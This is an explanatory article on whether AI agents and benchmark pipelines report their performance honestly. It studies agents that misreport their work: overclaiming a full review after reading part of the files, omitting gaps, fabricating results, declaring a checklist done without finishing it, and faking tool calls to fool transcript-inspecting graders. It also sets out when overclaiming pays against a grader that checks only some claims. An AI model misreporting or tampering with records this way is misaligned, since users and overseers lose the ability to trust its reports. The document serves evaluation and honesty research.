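# Honest reporting by AI systems and evaluation pipelines under incentives to overstate performance

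## What is an honest performance report?

AI systems now produce much of the evidence about how well AI systems work. Coding agents summarise their own changes, automated tests turn thousands of answers into one score, and companies publish these scores when they release a model. Honest reporting means that these summaries and scores accurately reflect what happened, even when a better-looking result would be rewarded.

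In a hypothetical case, a developer asks a coding agent to review forty files for security faults. The agent opens twenty-five of them, finds two faults and writes "full review complete". The developer reads the message and ships the code.

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps by calling tools, for example to open a file, and using each result to choose the next step. The *reporter* is whoever makes a claim about performance, here the agent, and the *reader* is whoever relies on that claim, here the developer. The *record* is the evidence of what the agent did: its tool calls, their outputs, logs, result files and the state in which it left the code. In this case it contains twenty-five file reads. The *harness* is the software around the model, which supplies prompts, tools and memory and limits time or cost. If somebody runs the same job as a test, a *grader*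 scores it. The grader can be a program, a person or another language model (an "LLM judge"). This review would pass with a grader that checks only the closing message but fail with one that counts file reads.

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 the 100-file source code of a billing service and asked for a one-page security brief. In one run, the model opened 41 of the files but wrote "I read the full service source". It reported none of the four faults the researchers had planted, three of which were in files it never opened.

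### Who reports to whom

The first reader of an agent's report is usually the user who set the task. The agent has the results of its tool calls in its context, the text a model can see while it works, but the user mostly gets the final message. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examines real sessions between developers and coding agents, and notes that developers increasingly hand off a task and come back to a report instead of following the steps. Sometimes the reader is another agent. An agent that resumes a long job depends on notes from earlier sessions, and one that delegates gets back condensed summaries. A false claim in such a report may never get a second check, because whoever continues the work reads the report without retracing the steps it describes.

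The company selling an agent gains from a flattering report because customers believe the job got done. The agent gains only in the sense that such reports scored well during training, which does not require it to want anything. Developers first train a language model to predict text. Later, in reinforcement learning, they let it attempt tasks, have a grader score each attempt, and adjust the model's parameters to make behaviour like that in the high-scoring attempts more probable. The score is called the *reward*. Smyth and colleagues note that an agent's reward is often a single number for a whole run of many steps. Training can therefore strengthen everything in a high-scoring run, including the closing message, even if no one has checked that message.

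Evaluation results reach developers mostly as benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking them. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes how a harness runs each task, usually several times because a model's output varies. A grader marks each attempt, and the harness combines the marks. In SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, the tasks are bug reports and similar issues from public software projects. An agent passes a task only if its change makes the failing tests pass without breaking any that already passed.

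Even combining the marks involves a choice. Suppose an agent has a 75% chance of succeeding at a task on each of three independent attempts. The chance that all three succeed is 0.75³, about 42%, while the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.25³, about 98%. The first is a legitimate measure for products that have to work every time, and the second is legitimate where one good answer is enough. Readers can't tell which measure a percentage represents unless the report includes the rule used to calculate it.

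*Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, treats summary statistics as insufficient on their own. It recommends that evaluators keep complete logs of the model's attempts and the LLM judge's grading, along with the model version and settings. One reason is that a model can score well without solving the task, for instance by finding the answers online or removing a failing test, and the average score doesn't show this. The developer's staff, unlike the evaluation software, often have a stake in the result, and they also decide how closely to examine a surprisingly good score.

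Beyond the developer stand the readers with the least to go on. The developer has the logs, the settings it tried and the runs it threw away; a customer has a chart in an announcement. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice from the US standards institute, names business decision-makers and procurement specialists among the users of evaluation reports. Investors and regulators are in much the same position unless they can demand more. What the developer gains is sales, funding or a quieter time with the regulator. (For a regulator the flattering number may be a low one, on a test of how much a model can help with a cyberattack.)

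A developer can also report an inflated score without knowing it. If benchmark questions have leaked into the training data, the model may do better on them than on questions it has never seen. NIST has started a testing programme that keeps models from seeing the test data in advance. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, the aim is to assess models more rigorously and objectively than public benchmarks allow.

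### Matching the report to the record

An honest report matches what the reporter's record supports and includes the gaps and uncertainty. In the forty-file example, the agent might write, "I read twenty-five of the forty files and found two faults. I did not open the other fifteen." The agent did the same work, but the developer now knows what remains to be checked.

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, put the comparison into symbols. Write *g* for the user's goal, *τ* for the execution trajectory (the full history of what the agent did and observed) and *R_f* for the final report. A function Φ judges success. It takes the goal together with either the trajectory or the report, and returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. The report overstates when

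$$\Phi(R_f, g) > \Phi(\tau, g)$$

In other words, the report makes the execution look more successful at the goal than it was. If the goal was to review all forty files, the execution gets 0 and the report "full review complete" gets 1. Similarly, in one situation that Guo and colleagues built, the agent has to download a document but has no working download tool, so it writes the document itself, saves it and reports a successful download. They count even an invented file as honest if the agent makes clear that it invented it, because the agent then claims less success.

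The inequality is a good core for a definition, but it is coarse when Φ has only two values. An agent that read 25 of 40 files and claimed to have read 35 would get 0 on both sides. Letting Φ take values in between, such as the share of files reviewed, fixes this (35/40 > 25/40). It does not catch a wrong detail in the account of a real success. In a session that Yang and colleagues analysed, an agent created four new to-do files and reported that the pending list had grown from six to fourteen, when it had grown to ten. The agent had saved the files properly, so both sides of the inequality plausibly get full marks even though the report was wrong. Catching such errors requires checking each claim separately, as Yang and colleagues do.

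Researchers disagree somewhat about how strictly to judge a single claim. *AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which coding agents build other agents, treats a report as unsupported only when the records contradict it. Yang and colleagues also count claims that go beyond what the records establish, while noting that missing support does not make a claim false. In one of their cases, an agent ran a program that checks code for errors and filtered the output down to a line stating that it had checked 236 files and applied no fixes. The agent then reported "All clean." That line does not contradict the claim, but it establishes only that a check ran, and a later check found a formatting error. The wider standard fits the definition here better, because a reader would act on "all clean" as if the agent had seen a clean result.

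A report can also mislead when every statement in it is true. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-terra, reviewing a payments service for Smyth and colleagues, reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules". This was true, but the model did not mention that it had left 85 of them unopened. Smyth and colleagues call this an *omission* and reserve *overclaim* for an explicit statement that the agent's own record contradicts. *Overstatement* covers both, along with any other report that makes performance look better than the record supports, whatever the cause.

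Benchmark scores are often reported without their uncertainty. Suppose a developer's model passes 73 of 100 tasks and a rival's passes 70. If the tasks are a random sample of the work that matters, each score has a standard error of about 4.5 percentage points. The developer can then say that the models are about level, but saying that its own is ahead would be an overstatement, even though both counts are correct. Under the International Network's guide, results should include standard errors or confidence intervals.

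An honest report also doesn't claim less than the record supports. An agent could avoid every false claim by claiming almost nothing, and a scheme that only punishes falsehoods would reward it for that. Yang and colleagues therefore propose testing an overstated, a faithful and an overly hedged version of a report against the same record. Their example of a faithful report comes from a session in which an agent tested a plugin's start-up against a stand-in for the real program, then assured the user that it would start normally, but it hung. The rewritten report keeps the successful test, identifies the stand-in, and adds that start-up in the real program "remains to be checked".

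### Good work, accurate reports and intent

Discussions of reporting often conflate three questions: whether the work was good, whether the report was accurate, and whether the reporter meant to mislead. Any combination of answers is possible.

Poor or unfinished work can still be reported honestly. Claude Opus 5, checking 240 mathematical proofs for Smyth and colleagues, read 74 of them line by line and missed one of three planted errors. It told the user how many it had read and called the 113 unread proofs in one folder "the main gap in what I'm telling you". In the case of the miscounted to-do list, by contrast, the work was sound but the report was wrong. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of agents under pressure, separates materially misleading reports from honestly reported failures in its scoring.

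A report can also be wrong even when there are good signs about the work. One agent in Yang and colleagues' sample merged a set of changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and wrote "Done", but it had uploaded to the wrong repository, so the user did not receive the change they were waiting for. An accurate account of effort does not guarantee quality, since agents that opened every file in Smyth and colleagues' reviews still missed planted faults in 342 of 1,055 checks.

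An honest report can turn out to be false. An agent may test its code, see every test pass, report exactly that, and then fail on tests it never saw. *AgentSWE* does not count such a failure by itself against the report, which seems right because the agent's evidence supported its claim. If the agent had written that the code would work in all conditions, that claim would have gone beyond its evidence even before anyone ran another test.

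Intent is much harder to establish. Guo and colleagues call the behaviour they study deception, yet they frame it "not as a maliciously learned policy" but as behaviour that exploits how little the user can see. Smyth and colleagues leave intent out altogether and ask only whether the agent did the work it reported. *Trilemma* (2026), a study of agents that negotiate team assignments for their users, keeps the word "deception" and defines it by behaviour: an agent systematically attempts to make another believe something false. ("Attempts" arguably lets a little intent back in.)

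This caution is needed because models often write out their reasoning before they act, and that reasoning can be motivated. *Trilemma* cites an incident report from the UK's AI Security Institute on agents that repeatedly reasoned they might be in a simulation, and so explained away evidence that they were dealing with the real internet and real people. People can dispute whether such an agent knows its statement is false, but the effect on whoever relies on the statement is the same. However, when presenting their work at a conference in 2026, Guo and colleagues added that the trajectory often shows an agent recognising that it is blocked and then deciding to substitute or fabricate. The record can therefore sometimes provide evidence of intent, though it provides much more direct evidence of accuracy.

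In the case of the forty files, the agent may have lost track of what it had opened, mistaken a list of file names for a review of their contents, or reasoned that nobody would check. In each case, "full review complete" is an overstatement because the record shows only twenty-five file reads, and the developer has shipped fifteen files that nobody reviewed. How much the agent is at fault does depend on which explanation is true.

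## When does overstatement become falsification?

A reader who catches a false report still has to decide what to do about it, and that depends on how the falsehood came about. Nobody would dismiss an employee or retrain a model over one lucky test run, but an edited log is another matter. In rough order of fault, from least to most, the main kinds of overstatement are:

| Kind | What it is | Example |
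|---|---|---|
| Chance error | A result or claim that luck or an ordinary slip has made too favourable | A model that succeeds 70% of the time in the long run gets 76 of 100 tasks right |
| Overconfidence | A claim firmer than the evidence behind it | An agent sees three tests pass and writes that the program will work on any input |
| Omission | Leaving a known gap or failure out, without stating anything false | An agent lists the two faults it found but not the crash that stopped its scan halfway |
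| Selective reporting | Publishing the favourable results among several without disclosing the selection | A developer tries five prompts and publishes only the best score |
| Misattribution | Reporting a number that came from a different run, metric or experiment | An agent enters its accuracy on the training data under "test accuracy" |
| Disregard for truth | Making a claim without regard to whether it is true | An agent writes that a web page displays well on phones, having never opened the page |
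| Fabrication | Inventing a result that nothing produced | An experiment crashes and the agent types a plausible figure into the results table |
| Tampering with the record | Altering or deleting the evidence itself | An agent edits a log so that a failed run appears as a success |

The order is only rough. Misattribution may be a slip, such as copying from the wrong row, and an omission that hides a dangerous fault can do more harm than an invented figure that nobody uses. The finished report often doesn't show which kind of misreporting occurred. A reader who sees "96%" needs the record to find out whether the number came from the wrong experiment or from no experiment.

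The plainest form of *falsification* is tampering with existing results or records. Scientists and courts had to settle what else the word covers, and how much it matters what the reporter knew, for human reporters long before anyone asked these questions about software.

### Standards for people

The US rules on research misconduct apply to biomedical and behavioural research with Public Health Service funding. The Code of Federal Regulations (2020) defines fabrication as "making up data or results and recording or reporting them". Falsification includes manipulating materials or equipment, and "changing or omitting data or results" so that the research record misrepresents the research.

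A finding of misconduct requires more than a false result. The researcher must also have departed significantly from the accepted practices of the field and acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. The institution has to show all this by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that it is more likely than not to be true. Honest error and differences of opinion don't count as misconduct.

The Office of Research Integrity, which oversees these rules, explains the three states of mind in its non-binding *Guidance on State of Mind* (2026). A person acts intentionally when they aim to carry out the act, and knowingly when they are aware of the act. Recklessness is "indifference to a known risk of fabrication, falsification, or plagiarism". An institution can't find recklessness merely because a researcher should have taken more care; the researcher must have known of the risk in the particular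 circumstances.

Investigators infer a person's state of mind from emails, file metadata, successive versions of a manuscript and interviews. The guidance lists signs that may indicate intent and knowledge, including falsifications that all support one hypothesis and a motive such as satisfying a referee. Honest error is harder to define. The US health department proposed a definition in 2023 but dropped it after commenters objected that it did not make the regulation clearer, according to HHS's *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024).

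Researchers call the grey area between honest error and misconduct "questionable research practices". Examples are running several analyses and reporting only the one that worked, or collecting data until the result looks good and then stopping. These practices make published results too favourable without anyone inventing data. Selective reporting mostly falls into this category. Misconduct rules are hard to apply to it, partly because they require a significant departure from accepted practice, and if a whole field picks its best analysis, no single researcher departs from the field's practice. A developer who publishes only the best result from five prompts could likewise argue that this is accepted practice.

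Fraud law draws a similar line. In *Derry v Peek* (1889), a case about a false statement in a company's prospectus, the House of Lords held that a plaintiff must prove actual fraud. The speaker must have made the false statement knowingly, without belief in its truth, or, in Lord Herschell's words, "recklessly, careless whether it be true or false". A false statement made carelessly and without reasonable grounds may be evidence of fraud, but it isn't necessarily fraud.

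The US False Claims Act, which covers false claims for government money, defines "knowingly" to include actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth, and requires "no proof of specific intent to defraud" (United States Code, 2010). In *United States ex rel. Schutte v. Supervalu Inc* (2023), the Supreme Court of the United States held that knowledge depends on what the defendant believed, not on what a reasonable person might have believed. The pharmacies in that case had to state their "usual and customary" prices, and the vagueness of the phrase did not by itself rule out a finding that they knew their claims were false.

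### Which parts transfer to AI agents

The comparison between report and record applies easily to AI systems, because it involves no state of mind. Recklessness applies in part, since an evaluator can replace "knew of the risk" with "had the warning in its context". If a search tool returns a notice that it has cut off the results, and the agent then reports a complete search, the agent has ignored a risk it was warned about. It is still unclear whether anything inside the agent corresponds to indifference.

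When a scientist's misreported results all favour one hypothesis, they suggest intent, because honest mistakes should go in both directions. The same pattern is weaker evidence of intent in an AI agent, because training that rewarded favourable reports could produce it even if the agent had no aim of deceiving anybody.

An agent is in some ways easier to investigate than a scientist, because investigators can read a log of its tool calls and rerun it on the same task with one detail changed. But the agent's own account of what it did is weak evidence. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that models did not reliably admit to cheating when asked and often did not mention it in their written reasoning. The institute therefore uses "cheating" without necessarily implying deceptive intent.

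In a misconduct case, destroying records is evidence against a researcher if the institution shows that the researcher did it intentionally or knowingly after learning of the allegations. An agent that overwrites its log has usually not been told of any allegation, so this rule would rarely apply. For evaluations, it works better to treat a claim as unsupported whenever its record is missing, no matter who or what removed the record.

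The human standards still apply unchanged to the staff who publish a model's scores, because they have beliefs and intentions in the ordinary sense. An employee who suspects that a score is inflated and decides not to open the logs is close to what the False Claims Act calls deliberate ignorance, even if the Act doesn't apply because no government money is involved.

### Judging by the record or by belief

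Researchers who test AI systems have avoided having to judge intent in two ways. In one, Smyth and colleagues compare an agent's report only with the evidence in its own context. This method needs no theory of what the agent believes, and evaluators can apply it to ordinary work that contains no pressure to lie.

The other approach is to find out what a model believes and check whether it says something else. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines lying as making a statement *S* that differs from the speaker's belief *B*, with the intent of causing the receiver to believe *S*. Each test starts from a proposition with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The model gets a "pressure prompt", a scenario in which the false answer would serve some purpose. Separately, the researchers ask it about the proposition in neutral terms. They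 ask the direct question three times and, for yes-or-no propositions, add two related questions. If the answers conflict, they record that the model has no belief about the proposition.

An LLM judge then extracts the answer to the proposition from each response, and a program compares the answers. A statement that differs from the model's belief is a lie, and a belief that differs from the truth is an inaccuracy. A model that wrongly believes the poverty rate was 4%, and says so under pressure, is inaccurate but honest.

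Ren and colleagues found that, across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). Their published lying rates ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2, though newer models have since replaced these. The pipeline agreed with hand labelling on 86.4% of 150 examples. When the researchers removed the pressure and asked GPT-4o whether it had been truthful, its answers matched their labels 83.6% of the time. That is decent support for the measurement, although a model's answer about its own honesty could also be false.

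MASK excludes omissions by design. It also doesn't count a confident claim as a lie when the model has no consistent belief about the subject. Ren and colleagues build the intent to mislead into their scenarios and do not check for it in the model. This is a weakness when the prompt asks outright for a falsehood, as about half of the disinformation prompts do, according to the benchmark's leaderboard page, Scale Labs' *MASK*. A model that writes a false press statement on request may help deceive the public, but it doesn't deceive the user who asked for it.

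Work reports pose a further difficulty because an agent's "belief" about whether its tests passed exists only in the session where it ran them. Neutral questions in a new session can't elicit that belief, and questions in the same session come after the agent has already committed to an answer. MASK's designers faced a version of this problem. In 27% of the private test set, the prompt contains the relevant facts. Scale Labs explains that the designers skip the belief questions for those items, so MASK comes close to judging them against the record.

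Judging a report by the record also has limits. It can't distinguish a misread log from a deliberate falsehood. If a faulty tool returns "upload complete" and the agent repeats it, the report matches the agent's evidence but is still wrong. Predictions, such as a promise that a design will handle a million users, often can't be checked against the record. The result also depends on how much the evaluator requires. Smyth and colleagues count a file as touched once the agent has seen a single line unique to it, so an agent that saw only one such line from each file and claimed to have read them all would pass.

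The record is the better guide for someone who relies on a work report, because that person needs to know whether the agent did what the report says. The belief test is more useful to developers who want to know why a model makes false claims, since a model that contradicts what it would otherwise say needs different treatment from one that is misinformed.

### Lying and indifference to truth

A reporter can also make a claim without having formed a view on whether it is true. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt described this case in his 1986 essay *On Bullshit*. A bullshitter poses as someone passing on information but doesn't care whether what he says is true, whereas a liar has to keep track of the truth to lead people away from it.

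Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, turn this indifference into a number, the Bullshit Index:

$$\text{BI} = 1 - |r|, \qquad r = \sqrt{q(1-q)}\;\frac{m_1 - m_0}{s}$$

Here *p* is the probability the model assigns to a statement being true, which the researchers measure with a multiple-choice question, and *y* is 1 if the model claims the statement is true and 0 if it claims it is false. The average of *p* is *m*₁ for the statements the model calls true and *m*₀ for those it calls false. The standard deviation of *p* across all statements is *s*, and *q* is the share of statements the model calls true. The result, *r*, is the correlation between *p* and *y*, which measures how closely the model's claims follow its beliefs.

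Suppose a model assigns four statements probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1. If it calls the first two true and the others false, the correlation is 1 and the index is 0. If it reverses every claim, as a thorough liar would, the correlation is −1 but the index is still 0, because the claims still depend on the beliefs. If it calls the first and third statements true and the other two false, its claims are unrelated to its beliefs, so the correlation is 0 and the index is 1.

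Liang and colleagues tested small Llama models as shopping assistants before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the reward reflects how people rate the answers. The assistant was privately told that a product had the feature the customer wanted, that it lacked the feature, or that this was unknown. Before this training, Llama-3-8b claimed the feature was present in 20.9% of the unknown cases and 11.8% of the cases where it was absent. Afterwards the figures were 84.5% and 67.9%, and the Bullshit Index had risen by about 0.29. The researchers conclude that the model had become "uncommitted to reporting" the truth more than confused about it.

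The models had seven and eight billion parameters and were trained for immediate customer satisfaction, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to current agents. The index also has a gap for work reports. An agent that writes "done" after every task never makes a claim with *y* = 0, so the correlation is undefined for the reporter one would worry about most. Indifference also shows up only over many claims, because a single false "yes" about a feature that the model could see was absent looks just like a lie.

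Researchers disagree over whether any of this language applies to software. Bergstrom and Ogbunu, whom Liang and colleagues cite, argue that AI has no beliefs in any meaningful sense and attribute the bullshit to its designers' intent. Liang and colleagues respond by defining "effective" belief as how the system represents reality and "effective" intent as which outcomes it prioritises. Ren and colleagues use consistency to identify beliefs, and found that larger models pass their consistency checks more often. A sceptic could accept these measurements and still not call a stable answer a belief.

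Hicks and colleagues (2024) separated "hard" bullshit, which misleads the audience about the speaker's motives, from "soft" bullshit, which shows indifference to truth without a hidden agenda. Soft bullshit is probably the safer description of an agent that reports success by habit, because it assumes the least about what goes on inside the model.

### Four hard cases

**A subagent's false claim.** A main agent delegates testing to a subagent, which runs nothing and replies "all tests pass". The main agent repeats this to the user. Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic's acknowledgement that Claude Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". Nothing in the main agent's context contradicts the claim, and it would probably give the same answer under neutral questioning, so both approaches clear the main agent even though the user received a false report.

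For file reading, Smyth and colleagues combine the tool calls of the main agent and its subagents into one record. This seems right for test results too, since the user gave the job to the whole system. The main agent could have written, "The subagent reports that all tests pass. I have not checked." If the subagent's reply contained no test output, the main agent had a reason to doubt the claim, and repeating it as fact was closer to recklessness.

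Suppose a developer runs a benchmark ten times, announces the top score and writes "best of ten runs" in a footnote. If the model has an independent 70% chance of success on each of 100 tasks, the standard deviation of a single run is about 4.6 percentage points, and the best of ten will average about 77%. This isn't selective reporting in the strict sense, because the footnote discloses the selection, and it isn't falsification either if the developer keeps all ten results. But most people will think the model normally scores the 77% shown in the chart. Careful readers will know from the footnote to discount the score, but not by how much. An honest developer would show the average next to the best score in the chart.

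Suppose a user asks an agent to analyse patient records. The agent can't open them, so it generates artificial records, runs the analysis on those and states clearly what it did. The agent made up data, as in fabrication, but it didn't present them as real. Its report is honest, although the task is unfinished. The results can show that the analysis code runs, but they provide no information about the patients.

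The agent also has to label the substitution in the data file and beside every result that depends on it. If it mentions the substitution only in its chat message and saves the file as "patient_records", the next person or agent to open the folder will probably think the data is real, even though the message was honest.

An agent might report that "tests pass" when it ran no tests. Taken literally, the claim doesn't contradict the record, because no test failed. But most readers take it to mean that the agent ran the tests, and a complete log with no test run contradicts that. The result of a belief test could depend on the question. The agent may consistently answer yes when asked whether the tests pass, because it expects them to, but it may answer no when asked whether it ran them. The second answer would make the original report a lie if the report is read as implying a test run.

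If an agent says only "tests pass" without having run them, the claim is best described as disregard for truth. If it adds that 48 tests passed in six seconds, it has invented a result, which is fabrication. If someone later runs the tests and they all pass, the agent guessed correctly about the code but still gave a false account of what it had checked.

### Matching the remedy to the kind

Chance error requires repeated runs and a stated margin of error. For overconfidence, it helps to compare how sure the reporter was with how often it was right. Omissions become harder if every report must list what the reporter skipped or could not do. Selective reporting becomes harder if the developer commits to the number of runs in advance and publishes all of them.

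The remaining kinds need stronger links between claim and evidence. Attaching a run identifier to each number exposes misattribution. Readers can guard against disregard for truth by rejecting any claim of success that doesn't cite the output behind it. Detecting fabrication requires somebody to rerun the work or inspect the raw results, because an agent that invents a score can invent a reference too. The only dependable protection against tampering is a log that the reporter cannot edit.

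None of these remedies requires knowing what the reporter intended. Intent matters for other questions, such as whether to discipline an employee, whether to distrust a reporter's other claims, or whether training has taught a model to hide its failures. A committee that can't prove a scientist acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly will not find misconduct, but that doesn't confirm the scientist's data. If the figures are wrong, the paper still needs a correction, and the same applies to an agent's report.

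## Why does training reward AI agents for overclaiming?

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior earned a high score, so an agent will learn to claim success after failing if such claims score better on average than admissions of failure.

### When a false claim pays

Suppose an agent has failed at a task and can either claim success or admit the failure. A claim that the grader believes earns a reward *R*. With probability *v* the grader checks the claim and finds it false, which costs the agent *c*. An honest admission earns *a*. The false claim therefore earns (1 − *v*)*R* − *vc* on average, and overclaiming pays when

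$$(1-v)R - vc > a, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad v < \frac{R-a}{R+c}$$

Suppose an accepted claim gets a reward of *R* = 1 and an admission gets *a* = 0.2. If a caught claim gets no reward and no penalty (*c* = 0), overclaiming has the higher expected reward until the grader catches 80% of false claims. If the penalty for a caught claim equals the reward for an accepted one (*c* = 1), this threshold falls to 40%. Raising the reward for admissions also lowers the threshold, to 50% when *a* = 0.5 and *c* = 0.

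Pass-or-fail marking is the worst case. A failed attempt scores 0 whether the agent admitted the failure or the grader caught a false claim, so *a* and *c* are both 0 and the threshold is 100%. More checking makes overclaiming less profitable, but it still pays unless the grader catches every false claim. (Right-or-wrong marking of questions rewards guessing for much the same reason.)

Overclaiming can increase without the agent reasoning about these incentives. Suppose a training batch contains 200 failed attempts, 100 ending in a false claim of success and 100 in an admission of failure. If the grader catches 30 of the false claims and *c* = 0, the false claims earn an average reward of 0.7 and the admissions 0.2. The training algorithm then makes claims of success more probable, so the next batch contains more of them.

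The relevant quantity, *v*, is the share of false claims the grader catches, and it can be much lower than it appears. A grader that opens every log but misses half of the false claims has a *v* of 0.5. An agent can lower *v* further by writing a more persuasive report or leaving less evidence against itself, for instance by never running a test that might fail.

The agent could also do the work. Suppose it can always finish the job, but finishing reduces its reward by *k*, perhaps because the developer penalises long runs. With *v* = 0.3 and *c* = 0, a false claim earns 0.7, so finishing is the worse choice once *k* exceeds 0.3. Smyth and colleagues argue similarly that as tasks become harder or more tedious, completing them takes more effort, while claiming to have completed them still takes little. They point out that METR, which evaluates advanced AI models, found cheating concentrated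 on its hardest tasks.

The value of *v* also differs from claim to claim. A test suite catches nearly every false claim that a program passes those tests, but it can't catch a false claim to have read the documentation. Training with a test suite as the grader could produce an agent that reports accurately on tests and unreliably on everything else. There is a similar split in the quality of the work itself. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, reports that training on self-generated data works where a program can check the answers, as in code and mathematics, and degrades elsewhere.

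### What the grader sees

If the grader sees only the final message, it has to give identically worded reports the same score, whether they are true or false. In the forty-file example, "full review complete" gets the same score after twenty-five file reads as after forty. The grader might still notice a contradiction or a file name that doesn't exist, so *v* isn't quite zero, but its only evidence is text that the agent wrote.

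A grader could discount all claims of success, but claiming success may still bring more reward than admitting failure. Suppose an agent completes half of its tasks and claims success on all of them. Its *claim precision*, the share of its claims of success that are true, is 50%. A grader with this figure might award each claim 0.5. That is still more than the 0.2 for an admission, so the agent keeps claiming success, and its real successes now receive less reward than they should. The discount would make admitting failure the better choice only if the agent completed fewer than a fifth of its tasks.

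Researchers described the problem before they measured it in coding agents. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang and colleagues (2024) examined reinforcement learning from human feedback when the person giving the feedback sees only part of what happened. Smyth and colleagues summarise the result as showing that such training can make the evaluator think an agent has done better than it has. For example, if an installation fails with an error message, the agent can repair the installation or hide the message. A person who sees only a clean screen will rate the two equally.

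*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) found that this kind of training can make models better at convincing evaluators without a matching gain in correctness. In the inequality, *v* falls during training because the same wrong answer becomes harder to catch. Tone can contribute, since assertive answers can seem more factual to human raters even when they aren't (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2024).

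These papers are about human graders. More recent evidence suggests that the obvious remedy, showing the grader the agent's full record, works only if the agent can't tamper with that record. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. According to METR's investigation, which Smyth and colleagues cite, agents that expected the scorer to inspect their transcripts tried out ways to tamper with them. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls.

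A grader with access to the whole record can also use it badly. Smyth and colleagues distinguish what a grader can inspect from how detailed its feedback is. In WebRL, a method for training agents that use websites, the grader receives the full trajectory but returns a single score, while AgentPRM scores the steps. A single score can still penalize a false closing message if the grader checks that message against the record.

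### The false claims of o3

OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, is the best-known case in which a developer has blamed its own graders. In 2025, Chowdhury, Johnson and colleagues at the research lab Transluce published *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, which Smyth and colleagues cite among the investigations confirming that models claim actions they never took. Users of o3 described similar behaviour. One user looking for somewhere to get oatmeal reported that the model claimed to have made several phone calls in eight seconds. Another reported that o3 cited private chats and in-person question sessions when asked for the sources behind a statistic about scholarships.

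Smyth and colleagues report that OpenAI later attributed o3's false claims about its own actions to graders that had rewarded attempts that looked successful. This is the inequality with a low *v*. OpenAI knows how it graded o3, so its explanation deserves more weight than an outsider's guess, but it leaves open how much of the behaviour the graders caused.

OpenAI also reported reducing the false claims by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure, which raises *a*. The GPT-5.6 models, released after that change, still gave misleading reports, counting omissions, in 93.6% of the runs they left incomplete in Smyth and colleagues' file reviews. This is not a clean test of OpenAI's explanation, because the models and tasks were different and nobody knows what the rate would have been without the change. But it suggests that impossible tasks are not the only ones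 that teach agents to overclaim.

### Apparent-success-seeking

In April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, named the broader pattern "apparent-success-seeking" in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*. An agent that does this tries to look as if it has performed well, possibly at the expense of other objectives. His evidence comes mostly from his own work with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on large or hard-to-check tasks.

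In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which can do other things while it waits for a slow operation, and to test the result. The agent wrote asynchronous versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests passed because nothing they covered had changed. In its report, the agent called this an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When he asked whether it had done the conversion, it said it had not. In another case, a script for setting up new machines printed errors showing that it had failed, but the agent reported that the task was done.

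He also tried to make the agent finish its work by using a program that let it stop only after it output a sentence declaring that it had completed an entire checklist. The agent sometimes output the sentence without completing the checklist.

Greenblatt suspects that the main cause is poor grading of hard-to-check tasks. The parts his agents skipped were typically those where they were more likely to fail and where a program couldn't easily check the result, so he guesses that training had rewarded leaving such parts out without mentioning it. The agents also avoided testing programs from end to end, perhaps because failed tests had coincided with low rewards. Opus 4.5 often declared a job finished just before it ran out of context, which would make sense if training had penalised long runs or counted runs that hit the limit as failures.

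All of this is informed guesswork, and Greenblatt acknowledges its weaknesses. He gives hardly any counts, and his tasks push agents harder than ordinary coding does. He also concedes that many of the examples could reflect a lack of ability. An agent that replaces a hard problem with an easier one may not realise that the easier one is worthless.

The agents' readiness to admit incomplete work when asked is also hard to interpret. Greenblatt takes it as a sign that they may have known the work was incomplete all along. But a direct question also prompts the agent to look at the work again, and its wording can suggest an answer. He mentions that when he asked an agent to look for issues, it sometimes assumed there must be one.

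Anthropic's published assessments are much more favourable than Greenblatt's account. Anthropic described a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, as its best-aligned so far on essentially every dimension it could measure. Greenblatt replies that companies improve what they measure, that his tasks differ from those of typical customers, and that commercial incentives may bias the companies' descriptions. Both accounts could be accurate, since an agent can behave well on the tasks its developer tests and badly on longer ones.

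Later in 2026, Smyth and colleagues measured the behaviour Greenblatt had described. They gave twelve models file reviews that could be completed, with no broken tools and no instruction to deceive. Every model misled the user in more than half of the reviews it left incomplete, so the behaviour isn't limited to one researcher's projects or one company's models. However, they deliberately made the reviews demanding, because simpler collections of files did not reliably produce the behaviour. Their results also don't show whether the agents were trying to appear successful or had lost track of what they had read.

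### A faulty reward or the wrong goal?

Smyth and colleagues suggest two ways in which training could have produced these reports. In *specification gaming*, the agent made false or inflated claims during training and the grader rewarded them. In *goal misgeneralisation*, the grader never rewarded a false claim, because the training tasks were easy enough that the agent always did the work it reported. The agent therefore couldn't learn from the rewards whether it was being rewarded for finishing the job or for saying it had finished.

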